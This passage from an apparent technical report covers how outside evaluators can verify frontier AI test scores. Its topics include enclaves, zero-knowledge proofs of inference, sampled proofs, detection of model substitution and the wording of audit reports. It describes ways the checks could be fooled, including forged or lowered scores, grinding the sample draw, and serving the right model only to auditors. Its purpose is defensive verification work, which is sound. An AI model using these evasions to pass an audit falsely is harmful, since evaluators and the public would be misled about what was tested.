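Because of these physical attacks, the security of the building matters as much as the security of the chip. A neutral site with guards, cameras and tamper-evident seals would keep both parties away from the server. The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, compares hardware checks on AI with the inspections of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which states accept because the inspectors are neutral. In another paper, the think tank proposes that Europe act as an international broker, offering secure computation and tamper-evident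 logs as a trusted third party.

American developers might not see Europe as neutral, since the European Union also regulates them. A neutral site also brings back the problem of an overseer who must be trusted with everything. An enclave reduces that problem because the site's staff would have to attack it deliberately to learn anything. The enclave and the guards protect against different people, so using both is much better than using either alone.

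Joint control avoids the need for a neutral party. The developer and the evaluator would each hold one of the two keys needed to open the server's cage, inspect the machine before the test and keep someone there until they had wiped it. An attacker might need only minutes alone with the server, so a single gap in the watch could make the arrangement fail. Joint control would be practical for an audit of a few days but expensive for one that runs all year.

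*Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* offers three ways of placing the equipment, which differ in who must be trusted, in the hope that more developers will accept at least one. It also calls for a pilot facility. Harack (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, similarly argues that for agreements between countries, investing in verification now could lower the costs and security concerns later.

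The parties could also run the test on two vendors' hardware, such as one server with an Intel processor and one with an AMD processor. This makes a false score less likely, because an attacker would have to forge both results, but it makes a leak more likely, because each server holds the weights and the questions. If each vendor's protection had an independent 10% chance of failing, the chance that both failed would be 1%, while the chance that at least one failed would be 19%.

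The failures aren't independent in practice. TEE.fail and DDRop each affected both Intel and AMD, and both servers would probably use NVIDIA GPUs. Using hardware from two vendors is therefore most useful when the evaluator worries more about a false result than a leak, for example when the questions will soon be public.

Using two vendors would improve secrecy only if the parties split each secret so that neither server held a readable copy. The servers would then have to calculate on the pieces without combining them, which takes far more computing power. A developer that keeps its weights on its own machines can supply a mathematical proof of the computation instead of relying on an enclave for the score, but producing the proof also takes a lot of computing power.

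## Proving a score with cryptography instead of trusted hardware

A zero-knowledge proof lets a developer show that a particular set of weights produced an answer without revealing the weights. The developer runs the model on its own machines and sends the evaluator each answer with a proof, a file that the evaluator can check on an ordinary computer. Tampering with the server can't make a false answer pass the check, so the evaluator doesn't have to trust a chip maker's keys or whoever controls the building.

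### From a calculation to a proof

The developer first publishes a cryptographic commitment to the weights. It then rewrites the model's arithmetic as constraints, which are equations that all hold only if every step is correct.

Consider one artificial neuron with secret weights w₁ = 3 and w₂ = −2 and inputs x₁ = 5 and x₂ = 4. The neuron multiplies each input by its weight, adds the products and replaces a negative total with zero, so its output is 15 − 8 = 7. Four constraints describe this:

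a = w₁x₁, b = w₂x₂, s = a + b, y = max(s, 0)

The first three are ordinary equations. For the last, the developer proves that its pair (s, y) appears in a table of permitted pairs. To claim an output of 9, the developer would have to break a constraint or use weights that don't match the commitment.

The developer records the value of every variable as it runs the model on a question. Solberg (2026) estimates in *Sable* that this record contains about 600 billion numbers for a model with 32 billion parameters and 16,384 tokens of text.

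The evaluator can test random combinations of the numbers instead of checking each one. Suppose the developer claims that C is the product of A and B, all grids of 10,000 by 10,000 numbers. Recalculating C would take a trillion multiplications. If the evaluator picks a random list r of 10,000 numbers, checking whether Cr = A(Br) takes only 300 million. If even one entry of C is wrong, the two sides will almost certainly differ. Proof systems run similar tests on committed numbers that the evaluator never sees in full, and they add random masks so that the results don't reveal the weights. The developer derives the random choices by hashing everything it has committed to so far, so it can't pick choices that would hide an error, and anyone can check the finished proof later.

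Models normally calculate with decimal fractions, and the rounding depends on the order in which a GPU adds them. Solberg notes that results can change with the number of requests a GPU handles at once, and that one changed word alters all the text after it. The developer therefore converts the model to whole-number arithmetic and runs that version in the test.

Proof systems do whole-number arithmetic that wraps around to zero at a large prime number p, which is about two billion in Sable. A total that was wrong by exactly p would still satisfy the equation, so the developer must also prove that no total is large enough to wrap around. The margin is small, since 32,768 products of 8-bit numbers can add up to more than 500 million.

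### Proving a whole test

In *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, South, Camuto and colleagues (2024) extended proofs from single answers to test scores. Their software reads a model in a common file format, writes the constraints and produces two keys. The developer makes proofs with the proving key and publishes the verification key so others can check the proofs.

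For each question x, the developer runs the model to get the answer f(x), then generates a proof π with the weights W as a secret input and x as a public one. The developer publishes (x, f(x), π, H(W)), where H(W) is a hash of the weights. A reader with 1,000 of these bundles checks that every proof is valid, that all the bundles contain the same hash, and that the questions are the ones in the benchmark with none missing. The reader can then count the correct answers.

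Publishing the bundles reveals all the model's answers, which a competitor could use to train an imitation. To avoid this, the developer can make one more proof that covers all the individual proofs and the marking, and publish only the score and the hash. This takes more computing, and somebody has to audit the marking code. It is also much harder for a programming test, because the proof must cover running the generated program. Both methods reveal the model's general architecture.

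South and colleagues proved outputs from several small models:

| Model | Parameters | Time to prove one output | Time to verify | Proof size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 30 | 0.1 s | 0.01 s | 13 KB |
| Small image classifier | 19,800 | 3.1 s | 0.03 s | 15 KB |
| LSTM, an older type of language model | 29,000 | 35 s | 0.10 s | 41 KB |
| Image generator (decoder only) | 1,065,000 | 142 s | 0.42 s | 1.9 MB |
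| nanoGPT, a small version of GPT-2 | 250,000 | 2,781 s | 2.69 s | 0.7 MB |

The computing resources needed for a proof depend more on the number of constraints than on the number of parameters. nanoGPT has a quarter of the image generator's parameters but needs almost five times as many constraints. Memory was the tightest limit, and nanoGPT's proving key alone filled 219 GB.

For a language model, one output is one token. If each of the 1,000 answers in the running example is 500 tokens long, the developer has 500,000 tokens to prove. At nanoGPT's speed, the proofs would take 44 years on one machine. The developer could divide the work among many machines, since it can generate all the text first and prove the tokens in any order, but the total computing time would be the same.

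### Why the developer still sees the questions

These proofs hide the weights from the evaluator but don't hide the questions from the developer, which needs the text to run the model. South and colleagues suggest that a benchmark's owner could keep the questions private and publish a hash of them. That would hide the questions from the public and from other developers, but whoever made the proof would still see them.

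In an audit, the evaluator would send its 1,000 questions to the developer and receive a proof with each answer. Unlike an API alone, the proofs would provide evidence that the committed weights produced the answers. The contamination risk would be the same as in any API test.

The developer could also generate the proofs inside an enclave. If somebody broke into the enclave, the questions might leak, but the intruder still couldn't forge the score. This would prevent the worst consequence of the hardware attacks, but it would make the test much slower.

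### Calculating on hidden data

Two other cryptographic methods can hide both the questions and the weights. In secure multi-party computation, each side splits its secret numbers into random-looking pieces. For example, the evaluator could split 7 into 52 and −45, keep one piece and send the other to the developer. Real systems use the same clock arithmetic as the proofs, so a single piece reveals nothing about the number.

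To add two secret numbers, each computer adds the pieces it holds. Multiplication is harder because the product depends on pieces from both computers, so they have to exchange masked values. They work through the whole model this way and combine their pieces only at the end, to reveal the score.

With homomorphic encryption, the evaluator encrypts the questions and keeps the key. The developer runs the model on the encrypted text without decrypting it and returns encrypted answers that only the evaluator can read. The evaluator never receives the weights. But each operation adds a little random noise to the encrypted data, and the developer must regularly run a computationally heavy procedure to remove it before it corrupts the answer. The developer must also approximate steps such as max(s, 0) using additions and multiplications.

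Researchers have applied both methods to language models. *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) reports that both add significant overhead, and that communication accounts for much of it in multi-party computation. As a rough illustration, suppose a model has 100 layers, each layer needs ten exchanges per token, and each exchange takes 10 milliseconds and carries 10,000 eight-byte numbers. Each token then requires 10 seconds of waiting and 80 MB of traffic. If the two sides processed all 1,000 questions in parallel, the waiting would total about 83 minutes, but the traffic would total 40 TB and take almost nine hours on a 10-gigabit connection. These assumptions are generous, because the non-linear steps usually need far more traffic and the estimate leaves out the time spent on the computation itself.

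Neither method by itself guarantees a correct score. A developer working on encrypted questions could run a smaller model, and the evaluator would decrypt the answers without noticing. Basic versions of multi-party computation also assume that both sides follow the agreed steps, and versions that detect cheating need more computation. The developer can't treat some questions differently, though, because it can't read any of them. For a model with a trillion parameters, an enclave is still the practical way to hide both the weights and the test.

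### Proving times in 2026

Proofs that hide only the weights have become much faster. In January 2025, *TopLoc* estimated that proving a 2,000-token reply would take about 23 days, or roughly 1,000 seconds per token. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* reports that another system from that year took 150 seconds per token for Llama-3 8B on a single processor core.

On 2 November 2026, Anthropic released FlashProve, which its staff built with researchers from EPFL, MIT and StarkWare, and described it in *Progress on provable inference for large language models*. The team tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, an open model that has 400 billion parameters but uses only about 17 billion of them (the active parameters) to produce each token. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports a speed of about 110 tokens per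 second on one H100. A proof still takes 72 to 94 times as much GPU time as running the model normally.

Solberg's system, Sable, appeared the same month. The table compares the two with other recent results.

| System | Model | Hardware | Seconds per token | Hides the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 400B (17B active) | One H100 | 0.009 | Yes |
| Attestable | Gemma 4 31B | One H100 | 0.019 | Not stated |
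| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B | One RTX PRO 6000 | 0.023 | No |
| VerInf | Llama 4 Maverick | Not stated | 51 | Not stated |

Anthropic said VerInf needed 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens, according to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026). The company Attestable hasn't published its code, so outsiders can't reproduce its result.

The developers of these systems measured the speeds themselves, and others may not match them. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) reran the 2024 system zkLLM using its public code and a different version of the GPU. The proof took about 25.5 minutes for a 32-layer model, whereas zkLLM's developers had reported 803 seconds (about 13.4 minutes) for a 13-billion-parameter model. Proofs also take far longer on ordinary processors. In *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026), a proof for 16 tokens from GPT-2 Large took almost nine minutes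 on 32 processor threads, or 33 seconds per token.

At FlashProve's speed, proving the 500,000 tokens in the running example would take about 76 minutes on one H100. The questions take up space too, and if each question and its answer together filled a 1,024-token window, the largest FlashProve accepts, the time would rise to 2.6 hours. Before the test, the developer would need about 39 minutes to commit to a model the size of Maverick. The evaluator would receive about 19 GB of proofs. Each proof takes 21 seconds to check on one processor thread, so a computer checking 24 at once could finish in about 15 minutes.

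The model in the example has a trillion parameters, which makes it larger than any model whose answers anyone has proved. Solberg found that FlashProve and Sable take about the same time per token for each active parameter, so the estimate should scale roughly with the number of active parameters. If the larger model used the same fraction of its parameters as Maverick, proving the answers would take a little over three hours. If it used all its parameters for every token, proving them would take about three days. Either time would probably be acceptable for an evaluation.

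FlashProve's window is a more serious limit than its speed, because many models now write thousands of tokens of reasoning before they answer, which wouldn't fit. Sable can handle 16,384 tokens. At its speed for long texts, proving 1,000 answers of 10,000 tokens each would take almost three days for a 32-billion-parameter model. But Sable isn't zero-knowledge. Solberg calculates that about 19,000 proofs would reveal the weights, so Sable is suitable only for models whose weights are already public. A single audit with 1,000 proofs would stay well below that number, but several audits and repeated runs could reach it.

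By default, a FlashProve proof covers only one token per request, the one the model rates most likely to come next. This is enough for a multiple-choice test in which the model answers with a letter. For a 500-token answer, the evaluator needs an optional mode that checks every token. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that this mode is just as fast. But it also accepts some tokens that the model didn't rate most likely. A dishonest developer might use this to steer an answer, so the evaluator should know how much deviation the check allows. According to Solberg, FlashProve also accepts a reply that the developer has cut short, whereas Sable checks where the reply ends.

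Evaluators have to trust the proof software instead of a chip. To reduce the risk of mistakes, FlashProve uses Lean, a program that checks mathematical arguments, to prove that its protocol is secure. It also includes a slow reference verifier written in Lean, which agreed with the fast one on every test proof, though the fast verifier could still have a bug. South and colleagues' method relies on public parameters generated from a secret random number, and anyone who kept that number could forge proofs. FlashProve and Sable rely on hash functions and don't need such a number.

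### Proving a random sample

An evaluator can reduce the computation needed by asking for proofs of only some answers. The developer first answers all 1,000 questions and commits to the answers. The evaluator then draws 100 at random, and the developer proves those. South and colleagues call a similar arrangement "predict, then prove", because the developer can return answers at once and do the slow work of proving them later.

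Suppose the model's true score is 70% and the developer wants to claim 73%. It has to replace 30 wrong answers with correct ones that the committed weights didn't produce. If p is the share of false answers and n is the number of proofs, the chance of catching at least one is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ = 1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

| Points added | False answers | Chance that 100 proofs catch one | Proofs needed for a 95% chance |
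|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 63% | 299 |
| 3 | 30 | 95% | 99 |
| 5 | 50 | 99.4% | 59 |
| 10 | 100 | Over 99.9% | 29 |

The formula treats each draw as independent, but the evaluator wouldn't draw the same answer twice, so its actual chances are slightly better. Reducing the number of proofs from 1,000 to 100 would shorten the FlashProve run from 76 minutes to about eight, and the three-day run to between seven and eight hours.

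The evaluator can do better by sampling only answers that help the developer. If the developer wants a high score, all the false answers will be among the 730 marked correct, and a sample of 100 of those has about a 98.5% chance of including one. On a test of dangerous skills, where the developer wants a low score, the evaluator should sample the answers marked wrong. If the developer had lowered the score from 70% to 67%, 30 of the 330 answers marked wrong would be false, and 32 proofs would be enough for a 95% chance of finding one.

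The developer must commit to its answers before it learns which ones it will have to prove. Otherwise, it could make those honest and falsify the rest. It also mustn't control the draw. If the parties derived the draw from a hash of the developer's commitment, the developer could keep making harmless changes to the commitment until the draw missed all 30 false answers, which would take about 20 attempts on average. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) includes experiments on this attack, known as grinding. The evaluator can prevent it by choosing the sample itself after the commitment, or by using a public source of random numbers that neither side can predict.

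The agreement should count a missing proof as a failed one, because otherwise the developer could blame a crash whenever the evaluator drew a false answer. Even if all 100 proofs are valid, the sample could easily have missed ten false answers. The evaluator could report that the developer is unlikely to have added three points or more, but couldn't confirm the exact score.

A proof can also cover only a sample of the computation behind an answer. *Seal, Then Sample* proves randomly chosen layers and tests the method on models from GPT-2 up to Llama-2-70B. If a developer falsifies only one layer, though, a sample that omits that layer won't expose it. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) goes further and checks only a few paths through the network. Committing to all the intermediate values took 5.8 milliseconds, compared with 388 seconds for a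 full zkLLM proof for Llama-2-7B. But each check discloses some of the model's weights, so a developer with secret weights would have to limit how many checks the evaluator could make.

### What a valid proof leaves open

A proved score applies to the whole-number version of the model. Ticong reports that the FlashProve team took 192 replies from the ordinary version and found none that matched the whole-number version's top-ranked token at every position. Scores may differ less than wording. Solberg found that the whole-number versions of two Qwen3 models scored within 1.6 points of the originals on MMLU and within 1.7 points on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. A gap of that size could still matter when two models have similar scores, so the developer should publish a comparison of the two versions of its own model.

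The proof also applies to the exact text the model received. If the developer adds a system prompt telling the model to answer cautiously, the proof will be valid for the cautious answers. The evaluator therefore needs to see the complete input, or at least a commitment to any part the developer keeps secret.

If the developer commits to one set of weights before it sees the questions, it can't test many variants and prove only the best one. But it could still commit to a model that it built for the audit and never offers to customers. Every proof would be valid, because the proofs show only that the answers came from the committed weights.

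The proofs would also be valid if the developer had trained the model on all 1,000 questions, because the weights would have produced the answers even if the model had memorised them.

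## Checking that the tested model is the one in use

The developer chooses which model to submit, whether the evaluator uses an API, a copy of the weights, an enclave or a proof. Customers may get a different model, starting at launch or with the first update.

Model substitution means serving a different model from the one that was tested or promised. Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, lists ways a provider can save money by doing this: send requests to a smaller model at busy times, store the weights at lower precision, skip layers, shorten the model's input, cut its reasoning budget or reuse an old answer to a similar question. Some changes are innocent, such as the load balancing mentioned by Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, in which an overloaded provider sends requests to another variant.

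A fault can also make the model in use differ from the one tested. Anthropic disclosed in 2025 that a bug in its service had gone unnoticed for weeks. The bug stopped the model from choosing its most likely next words, so it sometimes put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions. An audit from the month before would have overstated the quality of the answers customers were getting.

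### What counts as the same model

"The same model" can mean identical weights, identical behaviour or an identical system.

A hash shows whether the weights are identical, but identical weights can behave differently, as they did with Anthropic's bug. The serving software also affects the outputs. In *DiFR*, Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) ran one set of Qwen weights with two common serving programs, and the outputs differed about as much as they did when the team compressed part of the model's working memory.

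Two models behave identically if nobody can tell their answers apart, but whether anyone can depends on the prompts and on how sensitive the test is. *KBF* (2026) identifies models by the limits of their factual knowledge, and compressed versions of a model passed as the original. That may be enough for a customer checking whether a reseller is offering the right product, but not for an evaluator, because compression might lower the model's score by several points.

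An identical system also has the same number format, hidden prompts and sampling rule, all of which Song includes in the configuration a provider should commit to. For an audit, that configuration should also include safety filters, tools and any router that chooses between models.

Whether "the model" means the weights or the whole system depends on the claim being checked. It means the weights if the claim is about what a thief could do with a stolen model, because the thief would run the weights without the developer's filters. A claim that customers can't get help carrying out a cyberattack is about the whole system, including those filters.

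### Comparing outputs

The easiest check is to put the same prompts to two endpoints (the addresses where a provider serves a model) and compare the answers. Single answers are no use for this, because models choose words partly at random. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compare many answers with a statistic called the maximum mean discrepancy:

MMD = E[k(p, p′)] + E[k(q, q′)] − 2E[k(p, q)]

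Here p and p′ are two answers to the same prompt from the reference model, and q and q′ are two answers to it from the API. The function k counts the positions at which two answers have the same token, and E is the average over all pairs. Suppose two reference answers match at 12 positions on average, two API answers also match at 12, and a reference answer and an API answer match at only 9. The MMD is 12 + 12 − 2 × 9 = 6. If the API served the reference model, mixed pairs would match as often as the others and the MMD would be close to zero.

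To find out whether chance could produce a value of 6, the tester shuffles the two sets of answers together many times and recalculates the statistic each time. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles give a value that large, the tester concludes that the endpoints differ.

In simulations, Gao and colleagues used 25 prompts with an average of ten answers each, up to 50 tokens long. At a 5% false-alarm rate, the test had a median 77.4% chance of detecting compression or a watermark (a hidden statistical pattern that marks text as machine-written). It was much weaker at telling 16-bit weights from 32-bit ones. In the summer of 2024, the researchers tested 31 commercial endpoints for four of Meta's Llama models, at less than $1 per audit. Eleven gave answers that differed from those of Meta's published weights. The answers from one company's version of Llama-3 8B differed from the original's about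 as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo's did. The test can't show whether the cause was compression, a bug or a deliberate swap.

The reference can also be a set of earlier answers from the same API, so an evaluator can run the test without holding the weights. During the audit, the evaluator would save 250 answers to prompts it doesn't mind revealing, then send the same prompts again each month. This detects a change since the audit, but not a special version that the developer has served all along. If the audit runs in an enclave, the evaluator can collect the reference answers there and immediately compare them with the public API's answers.

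Cai and colleagues found the test much less reliable. They mixed answers from the original model with answers from an 8-bit version. For smaller models, the chance of detection stayed below 20% even when every answer came from the 8-bit version. For larger models, it fell to about 5%, no better than the false-alarm rate, when one answer in five came from the 8-bit version. Gao and colleagues had reported good detection of 8-bit models. The difference may be partly due to the shuffling, which Cai and colleagues used throughout and which Gao and colleagues warn can weaken the test. An evaluator should therefore try the test on known substitutions before relying on a pass.

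Other methods that compare text were no better at detecting compression. Classifiers trained to tell a model's answers from those of its compressed version were right about half the time, no better than chance. Asking a model what it is reveals its family at best, and a system prompt can change the answer. Llama-3 70B scored 78.2% on MMLU at full precision and 77.8% when compressed to 8 bits, a gap too small to detect in an ordinary benchmark run.

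Output tests are more useful for finding a complete swap. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applied Gao and colleagues' test to unofficial resellers of commercial models, and in one comparison two of the three endpoints sold as GPT-5 failed. Newer tests try to detect partial substitution as well. *API-TAIL* (2026), which measures how likely the answers are under the claimed model, had a false alarm rate of at most 6.9% on ordinary endpoints. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) also estimates what share of requests a reseller diverts.

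All these tests work only if the provider treats test prompts like any others. A provider that recognises an audit could use the right model for the auditor's prompts and a cheaper one for everyone else's. An audit is harder to recognise, but not impossible, when its prompts resemble ordinary use and are sent from ordinary accounts over a long period.

### Recomputing answers with the audited weights

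Someone who holds the audited weights can check whether they produce an answer that a customer received. Rerunning the prompt and comparing the text fails as a test, even when the provider is honest. Cai and colleagues sent 100 prompts to several API services and to their own copies of two models, always taking the most likely next token. No service's output ever exactly matched that of their own copy.

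The same model can give different answers to the same prompt because of the order-dependent rounding that also complicates proofs. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits. Adding 1,000 + 4 gives 1,004, which it rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010. GPUs keep more digits, but their order of addition varies with the chip, the software and how many requests they are handling. In models that send tokens to different experts, other customers' requests can also affect which expert handles a token. Karvonen and colleagues cite an experiment in which 1,000 identical runs of one large Qwen model gave 80 different answers.

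Their method, Token-DiFR, allows for these differences. To choose a token, a model gives every candidate i a score ℓᵢ. Most serving software adds random noise gᵢ, multiplied by a temperature T that sets how random the choice is, and picks the candidate with the highest total:

zᵢ = ℓᵢ + T·gᵢ

A computer generates the noise from a starting number called a seed, so a verifier with the same seed gets the same noise. The verifier feeds the provider's whole answer through the model in one pass and calculates the totals at each position. Because it always continues from the provider's text, one different token doesn't throw off everything after it. It then measures how far the provider's token fell short of the winner:

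δ = max(zᵢ) − z(provider's token)

If the verifier's highest total is 8.31 and the provider's token has 8.29, rounding could explain the gap of 0.02, but a gap of 3 would be suspicious. The verifier averages the gaps over many tokens and compares the result with the range it has measured on machines known to run the model as claimed.

More than 98% of tokens matched exactly in honest runs. The table shows how much text Karvonen and colleagues needed to detect several changes in models of 8 to 30 billion parameters, with false alarms held to 1%.

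| Change | Tokens needed |
|---|---|
| Weights compressed to 4 bits | About 300 for near-perfect detection (AUROC above 0.999) |
| Wrong seed | 100–500 for the two 8-billion-parameter models |
| Working memory compressed to 8 bits | Typically 1,000–5,000 |
| Temperature raised from 1.0 to 1.1 | A few thousand on matching hardware; unreliable for the 30-billion-parameter model on mixed hardware |

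A second version, Activation-DiFR, needs only two tokens to detect 4-bit compression. With each answer, the provider sends a few numbers computed from the model's activations, and the verifier compares them with its own. However, a provider could pass this check by running text from any source through the right model. This would save no computing, but it means the activations alone can't show that the model wrote the text.

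The provider can also keep the rounding differences out of its output. *LLM-42* (2026) describes a system that generates tokens quickly, recomputes them in a fixed order and releases them only if the two results agree. A verifier using the same software and chips could then check for an exact match.

Recomputing an answer is quick, because a model processes finished text three to five times as fast as it generates text. But the verifier needs the weights and enough GPUs to run them. The developer could load the audited weights into an enclave that recomputes a sample of answers and releases only the discrepancies it finds. The public service could then keep running on ordinary machines.

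Song's system moves the recomputation into a cryptographic proof, so the verifier never needs the weights. It checks the calculation the product actually ran, within a permitted rounding error, whereas some proofs require a whole-number version of the model. Song reports no false rejections in about 3.8 million checks of honest calculations on five models. But with the default settings, a provider could skip just under half of the computation, or replace just under half of the tokens, and still pass. Lowering that limit to 10% takes 2,073 samples instead of 315, and the proof then needs about 6.6 times as much computation. One proof for a model with 0.6 billion parameters took 450 seconds on a GPU, and Song hasn't finished the argument that this fast version leaks nothing about the weights. The work is a single-author preprint that others still need to test.

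### Attested serving

In attested serving, the product itself runs in enclaves, and each answer comes with a signed statement of which weights produced it. Schnabl and colleagues designed this as the last stage of the audit system described earlier. Their enclave fetches the audit record from the public log, and the developer loads the weights. If the weights' hash differs from the one in the record, the enclave stops. Otherwise it answers customers and signs the model's hash together with the prompt, the answer and the audit score.

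In *Attestable Audit* (2026), a separate design despite the similar name, an open-source server calculates the hash. Anyone can inspect the server, but the weights stay secret. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* hashes the weights once at startup, because hashing 1 TB for every answer would be far too slow. It then signs each answer together with the system prompt, using a key held in the enclave, which has much less overhead than getting a new attestation from the chip. Filters and routers outside the enclave would need their own attestation.

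Only the developer holds the weights, and the enclave slows the model modestly. Cai and colleagues measured the slowdown for Llama-3 8B on one H100. The enclave produced 2.9% fewer tokens per second with 64 requests at a time and 15% fewer with a single request. The wait for the first token was 9–16% longer. A model spread over many machines could slow down more.

Moving the whole service to suitable hardware is the greater burden. Song points out that this kind of attestation doesn't extend to Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium chips. The physical attacks on enclaves also apply here, and the developer may own the building, which would give it physical access to the hardware. A signature protects only customers whose software checks it, because a router could send everyone else to another model.

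A signed receipt is a weaker substitute. The receipts in *AEX* (2026) show who vouches for an answer, but not which model ran. South and colleagues propose instead that customers challenge a suspicious answer by demanding a zero-knowledge proof that the audited weights produced it. Each proof covers only one answer, though random challenges would give evidence about the rest. The product would also have to run the whole-number version of the model, or an honest developer might be unable to prove that an answer came from the audited weights even when it did.

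| Check | Who must hold the weights | Cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing outputs | Only the developer, if the evaluator has saved earlier answers | Under $1 per test for the Llama models | Misses partial substitution and some compression |
| Recomputing a sample | The evaluator, or an enclave that the developer loads | Hardware that can hold the model, plus one fast pass per answer | Covers only the traffic sampled |
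| Attested serving | Only the developer | About 3–15% of speed on one GPU, and enclaves for the whole service | Depends on the chips and on customers checking |

### How many answers to check

Suppose the developer sends 1% of requests to a cheaper model. Recomputing 300 randomly chosen answers finds at least one from the wrong model with probability 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%, by the same sampling formula as for proofs. If all 300 pass, the evaluator can report with 95% confidence that the developer diverted less than about 1% of requests in the period sampled.

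This assumes that the check always recognises a wrong answer. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) gives a formula for the number of checks that allows for misses:

m = ln(1/δ) / (εq)

Here ε is the share of requests diverted, q is the chance that one check exposes a diverted answer, and δ is the accepted risk of missing every diverted answer. With ε = 0.01, q = 1 and δ = 0.05, the evaluator needs m = 300 checks. If a check exposes a diverted answer half the time (q = 0.5), the evaluator needs 600.

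False alarms matter just as much, because a 1% false-alarm rate would flag about three honest answers out of 300, as many as the diverted ones the evaluator expects to find. The evaluator should therefore recompute flagged answers on hardware that matches the developer's before accusing anyone. Averaging all 300 answers would hide the three diverted ones among the 297 honest ones, so each answer has to be long enough to judge by itself. A 500-token answer is long enough to detect 4-bit weights, but usually not a compressed working memory.

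The 300 answers must also come from real traffic. If the developer picks them, it can leave out the diverted ones. If the evaluator sends its own prompts, the result may apply only to the evaluator's account. Customers could volunteer their prompts and answers, along with the seeds. Alternatively, the developer could commit to a log of all its traffic each day before the evaluator draws the sample, and customers could check that the log includes their requests.

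### When a change calls for a new audit

Developers change their products too often for every change to trigger a full audit. A workable rule is that a claim lapses when a change could have moved the result by more than an agreed margin, unless a test shows that it didn't. This rule requires the developer to commit to the whole configuration at the time of the audit and report every later change to it.

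| Change | Response |
|---|---|
| Further training or replaced weights | New audit |
| Another model added behind the same name | Audit that model too, or limit the claim to requests that don't reach it |
| Compression or a new number format | Run the audited test on both versions; new audit if the difference could exceed the margin |
| New chips or serving software with the same weights | Recompute a sample or compare outputs; rerun the test if the result falls outside the honest range |
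| New system prompt, filters, tools or reasoning budget | Repeat the tests whose claims depend on them |
| No reported change, but a check fails | Suspend the claim until the developer explains the failure and the evaluator has tested the explanation |

Further training is in the strictest category because its effects spread beyond the skill being trained. Gao and colleagues trained Llama-3 8B on a small set of programming examples. After a single pass, their test had a better than even chance of detecting a change in how the model continued Wikipedia articles. A developer therefore can't assume that an update to one skill leaves the audited skill unchanged.

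A compressed model needs a rerun of the audited test because the effects of compression vary across models and skills. Cai and colleagues found that compressing Llama-3 8B to 8 bits lowered its general knowledge score by half a point and its competition mathematics score from 20.4% to 15.2%. The 70-billion-parameter model lost nothing in mathematics. A general benchmark might not have revealed the smaller model's loss.

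Rerunning the same questions measures the change in score quite precisely. Suppose the old and new versions both score 70% on the 1,000 questions and disagree on 50 of them, with each version right on 25. The standard error of the difference is √50 / 1,000, or 0.7 points, so the true change is probably less than 1.4 points either way, which is within a two-point margin. But a rerun through the API exposes the private questions again.

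The parties should set the margin before the audit, because afterwards the developer will want a wide one. *Token Arena* (2026) gives an example of fixed cut-offs. It compares an endpoint's word probabilities with those of the original provider on 1,024 prompts and gives a score out of 100. It labels an endpoint faithful at 99.5 or above, quantized or modified below 95, and drifted in between. The score measures how much the outputs changed, not whether a dangerous skill improved, so a safety audit would need its own cut-offs.

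A developer should be able to release an urgent fix to a safety filter without waiting for an evaluator, as long as it attributes the old score only to the old version until somebody has repeated the relevant tests on the new one.

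## Writing the audit report: what a verified score supports

An audit report should identify who did each step and what nobody checked, because readers can't tell from "The model scored 70%" whom they have to believe. If the developer ran the model and the evaluator marked the answers, someone who distrusts the developer can still accept the marking.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends that every report state its scope, level of assurance, conclusions, reservations, reasoning and recommendations. The scope should list what the auditor left out and why, for example because time ran out or the developer refused access. If a developer refuses without a good reason, the paper recommends that the auditor draw an adverse inference, as financial auditors do. The report should keep such inferences separate from measurements, because a refusal may justify suspicion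 but doesn't reveal what the missing evidence contains.

Small changes in wording can make a finding claim more than the audit checked.

| Tempting wording | What the audit can support |
|---|---|
| The model scored 70% | Version 3.1 answered 700 of our 1,000 questions correctly, with one attempt at each |
| The developer never saw the questions (API test) | The developer received the questions and promised not to keep them |
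| The developer could not read the questions (enclave) | The developer could have read them only by breaking the enclave or getting a leak past our code review |
| The model cannot carry out a cyberattack | The model completed none of our 40 attack tasks in ten attempts at each |
| Customers get the audited model | We recomputed 300 answers drawn at random from November's traffic, and all were consistent with the audited weights |

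The count of 700 has no margin of error, but predictions based on it do. If the 1,000 questions are a random sample from a larger set, the standard error of 1.45 points gives a 95% interval of about 67% to 73% for the model's accuracy on the whole set. The score on a second run of the same questions would vary less, unless the model has a 70% chance on every question, in which case the standard error is again 1.45 points. If the model always solves the same 700, the score won't change at all. Auditors should state which prediction their interval refers to.

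### Two specimens

The names, dates and settings below are invented. The first specimen reports an API test.

> From 2 to 4 November 2026, we sent 1,000 private chemistry questions to the developer's API, requesting "Model A 3.1". The model answered 700 correctly (70%), with one attempt at each. We counted 12 refusals as wrong. If the questions are a random sample of their kind, the 95% interval for the model's accuracy on such questions is 67% to 73%. We wrote the questions and marked the answers, using a rule whose hash we published on 1 November. The developer ran the model, and we saw only the answers, so we cannot confirm which weights produced them. We set the temperature to 1.0, allowed 4,000 tokens per answer and provided no tools. The developer's safety filters were on, and we do not know its system prompt. The developer's servers received the questions as readable text. The developer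 agreed in writing not to keep them or train on them, but we could not check whether it complied. We had not sent these questions to any developer before. The developer commented on a draft of this report and redacted nothing. We did not fine-tune the model, test it without filters or check that customers receive the same version.

The second specimen reports a double-blind run with the same questions.

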